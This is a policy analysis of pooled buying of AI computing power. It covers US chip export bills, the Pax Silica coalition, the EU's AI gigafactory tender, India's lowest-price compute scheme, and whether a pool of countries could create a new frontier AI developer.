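How much this matters to a pool depends on which exports are covered. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described a version that would have put American buyers ahead of even allies, including Britain and the EU. The later House bill covers only buyers tied to "countries of concern" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The first version would put nearly every pool behind American buyers, while the second would hardly affect a pool with no members tied to those countries.

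Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that a foreign buyer could lose any deal at the last minute, which would make American chips less attractive abroad. The objection is stronger for a pool than for a single company. A pool may spend a year getting its members to agree on a specification and a budget. If an American start-up can then take the chips by matching the offer, the members have to start again, and some will give up.

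Faisal reports that Congress dropped the measure from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The House version was still in committee in April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5885*.

Part of the idea is already law for China, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires exporters of H200 chips to certify that a sale to China will not delay "any existing or new orders" from customers in the United States. It also limits shipments to China to half the number of the same chip shipped to US customers. Because the rule covers new orders, an American who orders tomorrow goes ahead of a Chinese company that ordered last month. Nothing like this applies to most other countries today, but a future administration could reuse the wording.

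### Three bills in the defence package

This year Congress is working on different measures. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal, his was the last approval needed to include them in the defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, so none of the three is law.

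The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. As Faisal describes them, neither act gives American buyers priority.

The Chip Security Act would affect an ordinary pool most. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia already announced on 30 November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for US government audits. A pool with its own data centre would probably face similar terms. Some governments will dislike letting a foreign power audit computers that run their health services, but a pool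 that accepted tracking early might find it easier to get licences for its Brazilian or Indonesian members. Tracked chips are harder to smuggle, and smuggling is the official reason those countries are on the list.

### Pax Silica

Besides controlling exports, the United States is building a group of governments that want secure supplies of the things AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. The group, Pax Silica, was launched in December 2025, and its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. The UAE and India joined in early 2026. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the EU signed the group's declaration in June, the same month Washington announced new initiatives to expand it.

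In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The partners have also discussed a $250 million fund, but it is unclear who would pay for it or monitor it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

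Pax Silica is not a buyers' pool, because its members do not combine orders. Signing does not guarantee a country any chips either. The clearest example is Singapore, which was among the first to sign. Less than a year later, Washington put it on the list of countries that need a licence. The UAE also signed and still needs licences for its chips.

Membership could still help in a shortage. The governments in the group will hear about new controls earlier and can complain to officials in Washington. Some of their countries also make things the chip industry depends on. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes chipmaking equipment. In the vaccine shortage, the EU could threaten to hold back exports because it had factories. A chip pool that included these countries would have similar bargaining power, which $3 billion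 from the UN fund would not buy.

Countries in good standing with Washington need a pool least. If they bought together and left out countries with poorer standing, they would probably get their chips sooner, and the countries left out would wait longer. A pool open to everyone would have more moral appeal but would get licences more slowly. COVAX tried to keep both rich and poor countries in by letting the rich ones keep their private deals, and the rich countries used those deals when vaccines ran short. A chip pool could instead ban separate talks, as the EU did, but Germany broke that ban even though the EU had a treaty, a common budget and a court to support it.

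## Joint purchases of AI computing in the European Union and India

The EU and India both pool demand for AI computing, but they buy computing time rather than chips, and the companies that sell it buy their own hardware. India asked for hours on chips that cloud companies already had or could install within months, while the EU is promising to buy hours in data centres that have not been built yet.

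### One buyer for eighteen states

The EU buys supercomputers jointly with European governments through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build and run up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Eighteen of the 27 member states had signed an agreement to jointly buy computing time in them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The other nine include the Netherlands, Austria, Belgium and Romania.

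EuroHPC runs the competition and signs the contracts for all the governments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It is therefore formally a central buyer, which is the tightest kind of pool.

The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which allows two kinds of support. The EU can pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or promise to buy access time worth the same amount. Early guidance from EuroHPC JU would have let each bidder choose, but the final tender allows only the promise to buy access time.

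The winning consortia must raise the money, build the facility and pass a technical audit before the public buyers pay them anything. They have up to 18 months from signing to do this, and the buyers then pay in instalments over five years. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, so the facilities should open by late 2028 and the last payments would fall around 2033.

This protects taxpayers better than the EU's Covid-19 vaccine contracts, which required large advance payments, but it helps the builders less. Suppose the EU pays €100 million in five equal yearly instalments. For a company that borrows at 8%, those payments are worth about €80 million on the day the facility opens, and they all arrive after the company has to pay for its chips.

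The public buyers get computing time for their money, so they subsidise the gigafactories' builders only if they pay more than the time is worth or take on a risk that other customers would not. News reports usually call the money funding for the gigafactories, which is a little misleading.

### A hundred thousand chips, or fourteen thousand

The tender has a lot for medium-sized facilities and another for large ones:

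| | Smaller lot | Larger lot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Firm EU money per facility | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU has firmly committed €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which the governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree on. Member states must at least match each EU payment, which produces the €10 billion in most headlines, but only about €2 billion of that is firm. Bidders must still present binding plans for the expansion, although they don't have to carry them out until the EU finds its share.

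EuroHPC counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), and by its scale one accelerator in Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin systems counts as 7.26 H100s. About 13,800 of these accelerators would meet the full requirement for the larger lot, and about 3,400 would be enough to open a facility in the smaller one. Both figures are much lower than the minimum of 100,000 cutting-edge chips per facility that McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. On the same scale, the 35,000 GB300s that the US government approved for G42 would count as roughly 159,000 H100e.

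EuroHPC's scale favors new chips. It counts a B200 as 3.2 H100s, while American export rules count it as about 2.3. For each of seven number formats, EuroHPC combines a chip's calculation speed with the speed at which its memory can supply data, then takes a weighted average. Formats that store a number in only four bits carry 22.5% of the weight. The newest chips handle these formats well, but the H100 doesn't support them and scores zero on them. Developers use such formats more for running models than for training them, so a gigafactory rated at 100,000 H100e probably has the equivalent of fewer than 100,000 H100s for training.

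### The 17% ceiling

For each facility, the EU pays the sum in the table or 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, whichever is lower. That cost includes chips, networking, storage, racks and software, but not the building or running costs.

A facility in the smaller lot would have to spend at least €588 million on equipment to receive the full €100 million. If it opened at the minimum size, that would be €23,500 per H100e, or about €171,000 for each Vera Rubin accelerator and its share of the other equipment. For the larger lot, the equivalent is about €214,000 per accelerator. Both figures are probably well above what a consortium would pay. A bidder that installs the newest chips and stops at the minimum size should therefore expect less than the advertised sum, which gives it a reason to build a larger facility.

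With matching money from the states, the public buyers would normally commit to purchases worth up to 34% of the equipment. States may pay more to get extra time, but the excess must comply with EU state aid rules.

### Pricing by performance

Comparing bids is hard when one consortium offers Nvidia chips and another offers AMD's. EuroHPC divides each hourly price by the chip's performance score, so that all bidders compete on the price of an H100-equivalent hour.

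Besides the use of chips, the price covers two services that public buyers want. One gives programmers a ready-made environment for building and training models, and the other gives ministries and small firms finished models they can use without AI expertise. The smaller lot splits computing time equally between the two services, while the larger lot gives 60% of it to the programmers' service.

Suppose a bidder in the smaller lot offers GB300 chips, which score 4.55, at €6 an hour for the first service and €8 for the second. The average is €7, or €1.54 per H100-equivalent hour. A rival offers Vera Rubin chips at €9 and €12. Its average of €10.50 is higher but works out at €1.45 per H100-equivalent hour, so the rival gets 100 points for price and the first bidder gets 94.

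However, price makes up only a quarter of the final score. Half depends on technical quality, likely impact and finances, and the last quarter on the size of the facility and the range of its services. A bidder that charges twice as much as the cheapest one loses 12.5 points out of 100. In the larger lot, opening with 70,000 H100e instead of 40,000 earns 5 points, the same number a bidder loses by charging 25% more than the cheapest one.

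EuroHPC has good reason not to choose on price alone, because a low bid is worthless if the consortium cannot finance the building. China could award its hospital tenders to the cheapest supplier because every medicine had already passed a quality test. But when EuroHPC also weighs other criteria, a bidder with strong engineering and secure finances has little need to cut its margin to win.

### When rents fall

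Bidders have to fix their prices for the whole contract, which lasts up to six and a half years. In the first phase, governments will therefore still pay the opening price in 2033, when the chips will be five years old. A private customer renting the same chips then would probably pay much less.

The second phase updates prices with a formula that keeps a fifth of the original price fixed. The rest moves with inflation in electronics and energy, and with an index of what cloud companies charge for three current chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If inflation was 5% and those cloud charges fell by 30%, the new price would be about 21% below the original. The formula is a sensible way for a pool to benefit from falling prices without holding a new competition.

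If rents rose by 28% instead, as B200 spot prices recently did, the same formula would raise the price by about 28%. Yet EuroHPC JU also promises that the cost per unit of performance will not exceed the level in the original bid. Before borrowing several billion euros, a consortium would want to know whether the formula or this limit takes precedence.

The rental index also has a small conflict of interest. Its inputs include the published prices of Nscale, a specialised AI cloud company that is preparing a bid with Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and two other firms, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Nscale's prices are only one part of an average, so the effect would be slight, but a bidder shouldn't have any influence over the index that sets its own price.

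### Who gets the hours

The EU and each state receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, whereas the EU shared out its Covid-19 vaccines by population. If Germany hosted a large gigafactory and matched the EU's €200 million, Germany and the EU would each control half of the public computing time. Two states can also share the matching payment, for example with one paying €120 million and the other €80 million.

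A state's promise applies only to a facility on its own territory. If EuroHPC chooses no project in Portugal, Portugal owes nothing, though it may still buy time in a gigafactory elsewhere on the jointly agreed terms. The purchase is therefore only partly pooled. There is one buyer and one contract form, but the money is divided into up to seven separate sums, and most of the states' share cannot move to a better project in another country.

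Cross-border projects partly offset this. For the smaller lot, Agence Europe lists five participating countries, including France and Poland, and eight more contributing ones, including Sweden, Estonia and Ireland. The Nokia and Nscale group plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). At least one site in such a project must reach full size. If a large site and a small one share a project, the EU divides its money between them in proportion to their number of chips. A site with 40,000 H100e would get four-fifths of the money, and a partner with 10,000 one-fifth.

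Countries that pay nothing can still benefit through the EU's half of the computing time, which the regulation opens to users anywhere in the union. This time is free for public bodies, EU-funded research and small companies' own innovation projects. A Romanian start-up could apply even though Romania did not sign. The EU may also give free time to developers of open frontier models, whom EuroHPC would choose through a competition. For very large training runs, the operator must make its best efforts to provide one undivided block of chips.

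At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent (H100e) hour, the €400 million of public money behind a large gigafactory's first phase would buy 200 million hours. Spread over five years, that is the constant use of about 4,600 H100e, or 11% of a facility that opens at the minimum size, so the operator has to find customers for the other 89%.

### Waiting for national budgets

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had not received any, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is probably weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for big contracts often file in the last few days.

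On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline again, but only for the smaller lot, which now closes on 4 February 2027. It wanted to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. EU funding requires matching money, which a bidder cannot count on until a parliament has approved it.

The AI industry group EAIF (2026) had warned in March that countries which had already adopted their 2026 budgets would struggle to promise large sums at short notice, and that a rigid scheme would reduce the number of participants. EuroHPC JU had earlier planned to accept provisional promises if states confirmed them six weeks before bids closed. If that rule still holds, governments have until 24 December under the new deadline to confirm their promises, by which time most parliaments will have passed their 2027 budgets.

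The five countries in the larger lot are Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Portugal has set aside up to €200 million, exactly the minimum match, for computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Bidding for this lot closed on 3 December, and no list of bidders had appeared by 5 December.

COVAX lost its place in the vaccine queue because its money came late. The EU has a milder version of the same problem, even though its members are rich and have bought together before, because eighteen governments each have their own budget calendar. If a generation of chips lasts two years, a twelve-week delay takes up about a tenth of it.

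### Hyperscalers as the main customers

The other 89% can include capacity for anchor customers, which reserve a large part of a facility for a long time. The tender allows "global service providers and international industrial partners (e.g. hyperscalers)" to be anchor customers. They can run their part independently, and the services they sell from it may fall outside the EU's sovereignty conditions. The operator still has to screen all users, including the hyperscalers' own customers.

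Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that this undermines the purpose of the scheme. The EU wants to depend less on American cloud companies, but those companies are among the few customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable. Public money would help finance data centres that mostly serve Microsoft or Amazon. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, notes that operators of new European data centres already lease much of their space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts let them recover their investment sooner.

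EuroHPC expected this criticism and requires bidders to explain how they will manage the risk of relying on a few large customers, and how and when they will bring in more European ones. Its case for admitting hyperscalers is mainly practical. A gigafactory costs an estimated €4–5 billion, the public buyers will use only a small part of it, and banks will want signed contracts for the rest. Excluding American customers might well leave the EU with no gigafactories.

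Open Future is right that this is a poor way to reduce dependence on American companies, at least in the early years. I am less worried about it as a way to secure computing for public users, because a contract guarantees their hours no matter who else uses the facilities. EAIF proposed a compromise that would reserve capacity for European users, give priority to start-ups and researchers, and admit others only with prior approval. This would serve the stated aim better but make the facilities harder to finance.

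Open Future's article also points out, perhaps more importantly, that the EU is assuming European companies and researchers will need very large, concentrated facilities of this kind. If they mostly want to adapt and run existing models, smaller data centres close to their users might be enough, and the operators of half-empty gigafactories would have even more reason to turn to the hyperscalers.

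### India's lowest price for everyone

India's scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, more than 40% of it for computing. In August 2024 the government, which does not build or own the data centres, invited cloud companies to quote an hourly price for each type of chip they could offer to Indian users.

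The lowest quote for a given chip set its price, and other bidders could join the approved list only by matching it. For example, if three companies quote ₹120, ₹140 and ₹170 an hour for the same chip, and the second agrees to ₹120 but the third refuses, users can choose between two suppliers at ₹120, and the third sells nothing through the scheme.

In January 2025 the Indian government announced that ten companies would offer about 18,700 accelerators, including nearly 13,000 H100s. The average price was ₹115.85 (about $1.34) an hour, reportedly 42% below the market price. One of the companies, Yotta, offered about half of the chips.

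The 42% figure probably overstates what pooling achieved. The average mixes H100s with cheaper chips, so it depends on how the government weighted the market prices it used for comparison. Small customers pay the published hourly prices without negotiating, but a company that rented a thousand chips for a year would have got a discount anyway. The savings that Dubois and colleagues found for medicines shrank by more than half under closer comparison, and something similar could easily happen here.

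The matching rule also weakens the incentive to bid low. In an ordinary tender, a company bids low because the winner gets the order. Under the Indian rule, a company can bid high and then match the lowest bid, so the lowest bidder gains no exclusive sales and sets a low price for itself and all its rivals. Prices were low anyway, perhaps because at least one company had idle chips or badly wanted a place in a government programme.

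However, the rule benefits users by giving them a single low price without the dependence on one supplier that was the weakness of China's hospital tenders. If one company's data centre fails, another on the list can sell the same hours at the same price.

### Subsidies, later rounds and complaints

The government also pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users, such as start-ups, universities and public bodies. Reports often combine this subsidy with the separate saving from the tender. If ₹115.85 was 42% below the market price, the market price was about ₹200. The tender took off ₹84 and a full subsidy takes off another ₹46, so the user pays about ₹70. Taxpayers therefore fund roughly a third of the total reduction.

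Later rounds expanded the list to about 34,000 accelerators by May 2025 and later to about 38,000. In February 2026 the IT minister announced that India would add another 20,000. The government said users paid an average of about ₹65 an hour after the third round. If those users received the full 40% subsidy, suppliers were getting about ₹108, only 6% or 7% less than in the first round. Most of the saving from competition evidently came in the first round.

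Bidders have complained about their costs and about contracts that are too short. Both complaints are plausible. A company on the list can sell through the scheme but has no guaranteed orders. It has to buy chips that will take several years to pay for themselves, without knowing whether enough users will choose it over rivals charging the same price. Higher memory prices make new hardware more expensive, but the company still has to match the bid of its most optimistic rival.

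A low fixed price also becomes harder to honour when market prices rise. If another customer will pay much more than the listed price, an Indian cloud company will want to give that customer its new chips and leave the older ones for the government's users. Those users would then wait longer for chips, even though the official price stayed low.

### Guaranteed orders and quick access

The two schemes solve different problems:

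| | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Who is pooled | The EU and 18 governments | Users within one country |
| What they buy | Time in facilities still to be built | Time on chips that cloud companies supply |
| Guaranteed purchase | Yes, for five years | No |
| How the price is set | Each winner charges its own bid | Everyone matches the lowest bid for each chip |
| What users pay | Nothing, for many users of the EU's time | The listed price, less up to 40% |
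| Main risk for the supplier | Finding customers for the rest of the facility | Too few users, or costs above the listed price |

Users in India could apply for computing time within about a year of the first tender, while the EU's facilities will open more than two years after theirs. India could also add chips every few months, including new models as they came out.

The EU's promise should do more than India's scheme to get new data centres built, because a company can show a bank a five-year contract. The promise also eases the hold-up problem that vaccine makers faced, which India's scheme does little to address.

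Neither scheme is a close model for a pool of poorer countries. India is a single state with one budget and a large domestic cloud industry. The EU has a treaty, a common budget and an agency with experience buying supercomputers. Kenya and Peru could copy India's price rule fairly easily if several cloud companies wanted their business, but they would find it much harder to make a commitment for 2033 that a bank would consider credible.

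### Whose margin pays for the discount

When a user pays less per hour of computing, the saving may come from a government subsidy or from lower profits for the cloud company or chipmaker. It may also come from the pool keeping its chips in use more of the time, which need not reduce anyone's profit.

This last source can be large. Suppose a cloud company spends $40,000 to install an accelerator and keeps it for five years. To recover that cost, the company must charge $1.83 an hour if customers use the accelerator half the time, but only $1.01 if they use it 90% of the time. The higher use would let the company cut its price by 44%, slightly more than India's reported saving, without reducing its profit or paying less for the chip.

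The EU's guaranteed purchase should produce some of this saving, and EuroHPC JU asks bidders to reflect it in their prices. But the guarantee covers only around a tenth of a large facility. India guaranteed no use, so its bidders either expected plenty of customers or accepted thinner margins. Their complaints suggest that thinner margins account for at least some of the discount.

The chipmakers, by contrast, had little reason to make concessions. Nvidia is not a party to either scheme's contracts. Each Indian cloud company buys its own hardware, and the EU leaves each consortium to do the same. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) describes the letters of intent that the Commission has signed with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as a way to make sure the consortia can get chips, and it mentions no discount.

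Europe has also weakened its bargaining position. In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, it pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, the subject of CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*. Having publicly promised to buy, it cannot easily threaten to walk away. The consortia's purchases would be too small to make up for this. Even if they spent the entire €30 billion of hoped-for public and private investment on Nvidia's products, that would equal about a month of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest quarter's pace.

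The EU tender could affect chip prices in one way. It compares bids by performance, so a consortium gains points if it finds a cheaper chip for the same work. AMD's MI455X scores 6.80, close to the 7.26 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, so a consortium could use an offer from AMD to press Nvidia for a better price, or buy from AMD. The incentive is weak because price counts for only a quarter of the score and Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. A company that rents out chips of its own design, such as Google, is in a different position because it earns the margins on both the chips and the rental, and could give up part of either.

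This is an inference from how the schemes work, because the chip prices that these suppliers pay are private. It fits the evidence quite well, as Nvidia's gross margin rose over the past year, when India's list was already in use. India's orders are too small to have moved that margin either way, and their size is one reason to doubt that they got a discount.

If cloud companies do provide most of the saving, a pool can only lower prices so far. Many specialised cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips, and they have far less profit to give up than Nvidia. A pool that demands prices that are too low will lose bidders, much as UNICEF lost makers of the pentavalent vaccine.

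The same regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts with chipmakers for scarce components such as AI processors, and all the consortia could then use those contracts. Seven gigafactories at their full minimum size would need 600,000 H100e, which is about 83,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators or 88,000 of AMD's MI455X. Nvidia doesn't need an order of that size, so AMD has much more reason to offer a good price.

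## Whether a buyers' pool would create new frontier developers

If the EU's gigafactories open as planned, Europe will have far more compute than it has today. Companies and ministries might use all of the new capacity to run and adapt other developers' models. Universities and start-ups might also train their own models, some way behind the best. A new frontier developer would need a very large block of the compute for itself.

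Training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 30 or so times as many GPU-hours as training Apertus, Switzerland's open language model. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Apertus took more than 10 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so Grok-3 would have needed about 320 million H100-hours.

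A pool could easily support projects the size of Apertus. Christoph doubts that such projects are good value for a government that mainly wants capable AI, because the same money would buy access to stronger commercial models. But Apertus gives its users independence from closed providers, and anyone can build on it. Christoph also thinks countries too small to interest suppliers could pool their purchases or share facilities. Neither projects like Apertus nor these forms of cooperation require a frontier developer.

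### What the largest developers already use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
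| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has the clearest growth record, because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in those two years or roughly fourfold a year, because chips also became more efficient.

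Growth at the other four is harder to measure. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. SpaceXAI planned to expand one of its data centres, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI can't give growth rates for Google DeepMind and Meta because it is unclear how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed.

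The table leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI has not yet covered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) cites the leading Chinese laboratories as examples of developers that compete globally with fewer resources. SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e is therefore a reference point rather than the minimum needed to compete.

### Seven facilities against one developer

At their minimum full size, the EU's seven gigafactories would have 600,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about that much, most of it in two data centres, and OpenAI had about three times as much.

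Private customers would use most of the computing capacity. The EU and its member states will normally pay for at most 34% of the computing equipment. If they received a matching share of the capacity, the public part would be 204,000 H100e, a third of SpaceXAI's fleet. Universities, ministries and small companies across the EU would share it. This would be enough for about 180 projects the size of Apertus every year, which would help researchers but do little to create a frontier developer.

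Even 204,000 is probably too high. It assumes that companies build and expand all seven facilities, although the EU has not secured the money for the expansion. At the minimum opening size, the total would be only 220,000 H100e, and the public part about 75,000. The estimate also assumes that every government matches the EU's maximum payment. Finally, it assumes that a euro spent on computing time buys as much capacity as a euro spent on chips, although the hourly price must also cover buildings, electricity and the operator's profit. At the €2 an hour assumed earlier, the full €10 billion of public money would buy 5 billion H100e-hours, enough to run about 114,000 H100e constantly for five years.

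The units don't quite match either, because Epoch AI compares chips only by their peak speed on 8-bit calculations. A facility full of B200s that EuroHPC rates at 100,000 H100e would come to about 72,000 on Epoch AI's scale. The gap will differ for newer chips, so the comparison is rough.

A bigger problem is that the facilities will probably not open until late 2028, three years after the date of Epoch AI's estimates. The next table shows how large SpaceXAI's fleet would be by then at different rates of growth:

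| SpaceXAI's growth | Its fleet at the end of 2028 | All seven facilities, as a share | Public part, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 4.9 million H100e | 12% | 4% |
| Triples every year | 16.6 million H100e | 4% | 1% |
| Quadruples every year | 39.4 million H100e | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leaders cannot keep quadrupling their compute for long. The world's total was growing only about threefold a year, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even in the first row, where SpaceXAI grows at half OpenAI's recent pace, the seven facilities come to only an eighth of SpaceXAI's fleet.

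Recent deliveries also suggest that the EU's plans are small. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than three times the combined capacity of the seven facilities.

### The final training run is only part of the bill

A developer has to run many experiments to decide what to train and how, and some of them fail. Governments sometimes ask whether they can afford one large training run, which leaves out the compute for these experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Other laboratories show the same pattern.

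If a European laboratory had the entire public part, 204,000 H100e, in one place, it could repeat Grok-3's training run in about 65 days. If it also used twice as much compute for experiments as for the training run, the whole project would take about six and a half months. That is quite feasible, but Grok-3 would be about four years old by then.

The main forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. If that held, the largest run four years after Grok-3 would use nearly 450 times as much compute as Grok-3 did, and all seven gigafactories together would need about 27 years to complete it. Growth may well be slower, and better methods may achieve the same results with less compute. Even so, the laboratory would need a very large gain in efficiency to make up the difference.

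A publicly funded laboratory without customers could use all of its chips for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, which left roughly 870,000 H100e for research and training at the end of the year. But the public laboratory would have no revenue, so its members would have to keep paying for every new generation of chips.

### Staff, data, power and customers

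SpaceXAI and Meta show that compute alone is not enough to make a company a frontier developer. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. It could evidently make more from those chips by renting them out than by developing its own models. Meta had plenty of chips and data, but Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, think it struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers.

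The blueprint is optimistic that a group of countries could recruit such people. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This is a weak measure of who would move. It includes a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California and has a house, a family and a large amount of stock there. Citations are also a poor measure of who can keep a training run working on 100,000 chips.

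Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. This is somewhat encouraging for new developers elsewhere, because a European laboratory might find it easier to keep people than to bring them back. But the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and its laboratories can pay extremely well.

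Researchers at the leading companies also have better tools. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A newcomer's staff would have to buy such agents from a rival or manage with weaker ones. If AI does a growing share of AI research, this disadvantage will grow.

Data is probably a smaller obstacle. Much of the text used to train frontier models is public, and members could share the high cost of paying experts to write and mark examples. They could also contribute national archives or health records, though privacy law would limit this. Laboratories with many customers also see where their models fail in everyday work, an advantage a pool can't easily buy.

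A pool could handle the power needs of its first facilities. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, 600,000 H100e would take about 650 megawatts, or just over 90 megawatts at each of seven sites, and newer chips would need less. But keeping up with frontier developers would soon take far more power. OpenAI has forecast that its capacity will exceed ten gigawatts in 2027. Few places in Europe could connect even one gigawatt quickly, and spreading the chips over many sites makes it harder to train a single model on them.

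Revenue may be the hardest thing for a newcomer to match. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company had been losing money. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection for 2025 of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue. Investors covered the losses because they expected this kind of growth. A group of finance ministries would have to be as patient, without the prospect of owning shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

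China's developers are the best evidence that a company can stay near the frontier with much less revenue than the leaders. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A well-run joint laboratory could perhaps stay a similar distance behind for a fraction of the leaders' spending, especially since the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Whether it would count as a frontier developer depends on how much a lag of six or seven months matters.

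### The case for a joint developer

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a blueprint by 29 authors, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. They propose that countries with strong research but too little money or compute to compete alone should build frontier models together.

The proposal's economic argument is sound. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can save money by sharing the cost. If a training run costs $5 billion, ten countries can pay $500 million each and all get the model. Pooling saves little on running the model, because each country's bill grows with its number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site that summarises the proposal, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. It concludes that countries should share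 the training and each handle their own inference.

Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned compute in Europe and its partners is likely to be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures exclude salaries, and each covers a single run or cluster, not a year's budget.

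The projections already look low. The blueprint put training runs at about $1.1 billion in 2026, though it notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. The timetable has also slipped. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories with over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. The EU now plans a similar total in H100-equivalents, but the facilities will open at least a year later and reach that size even later.

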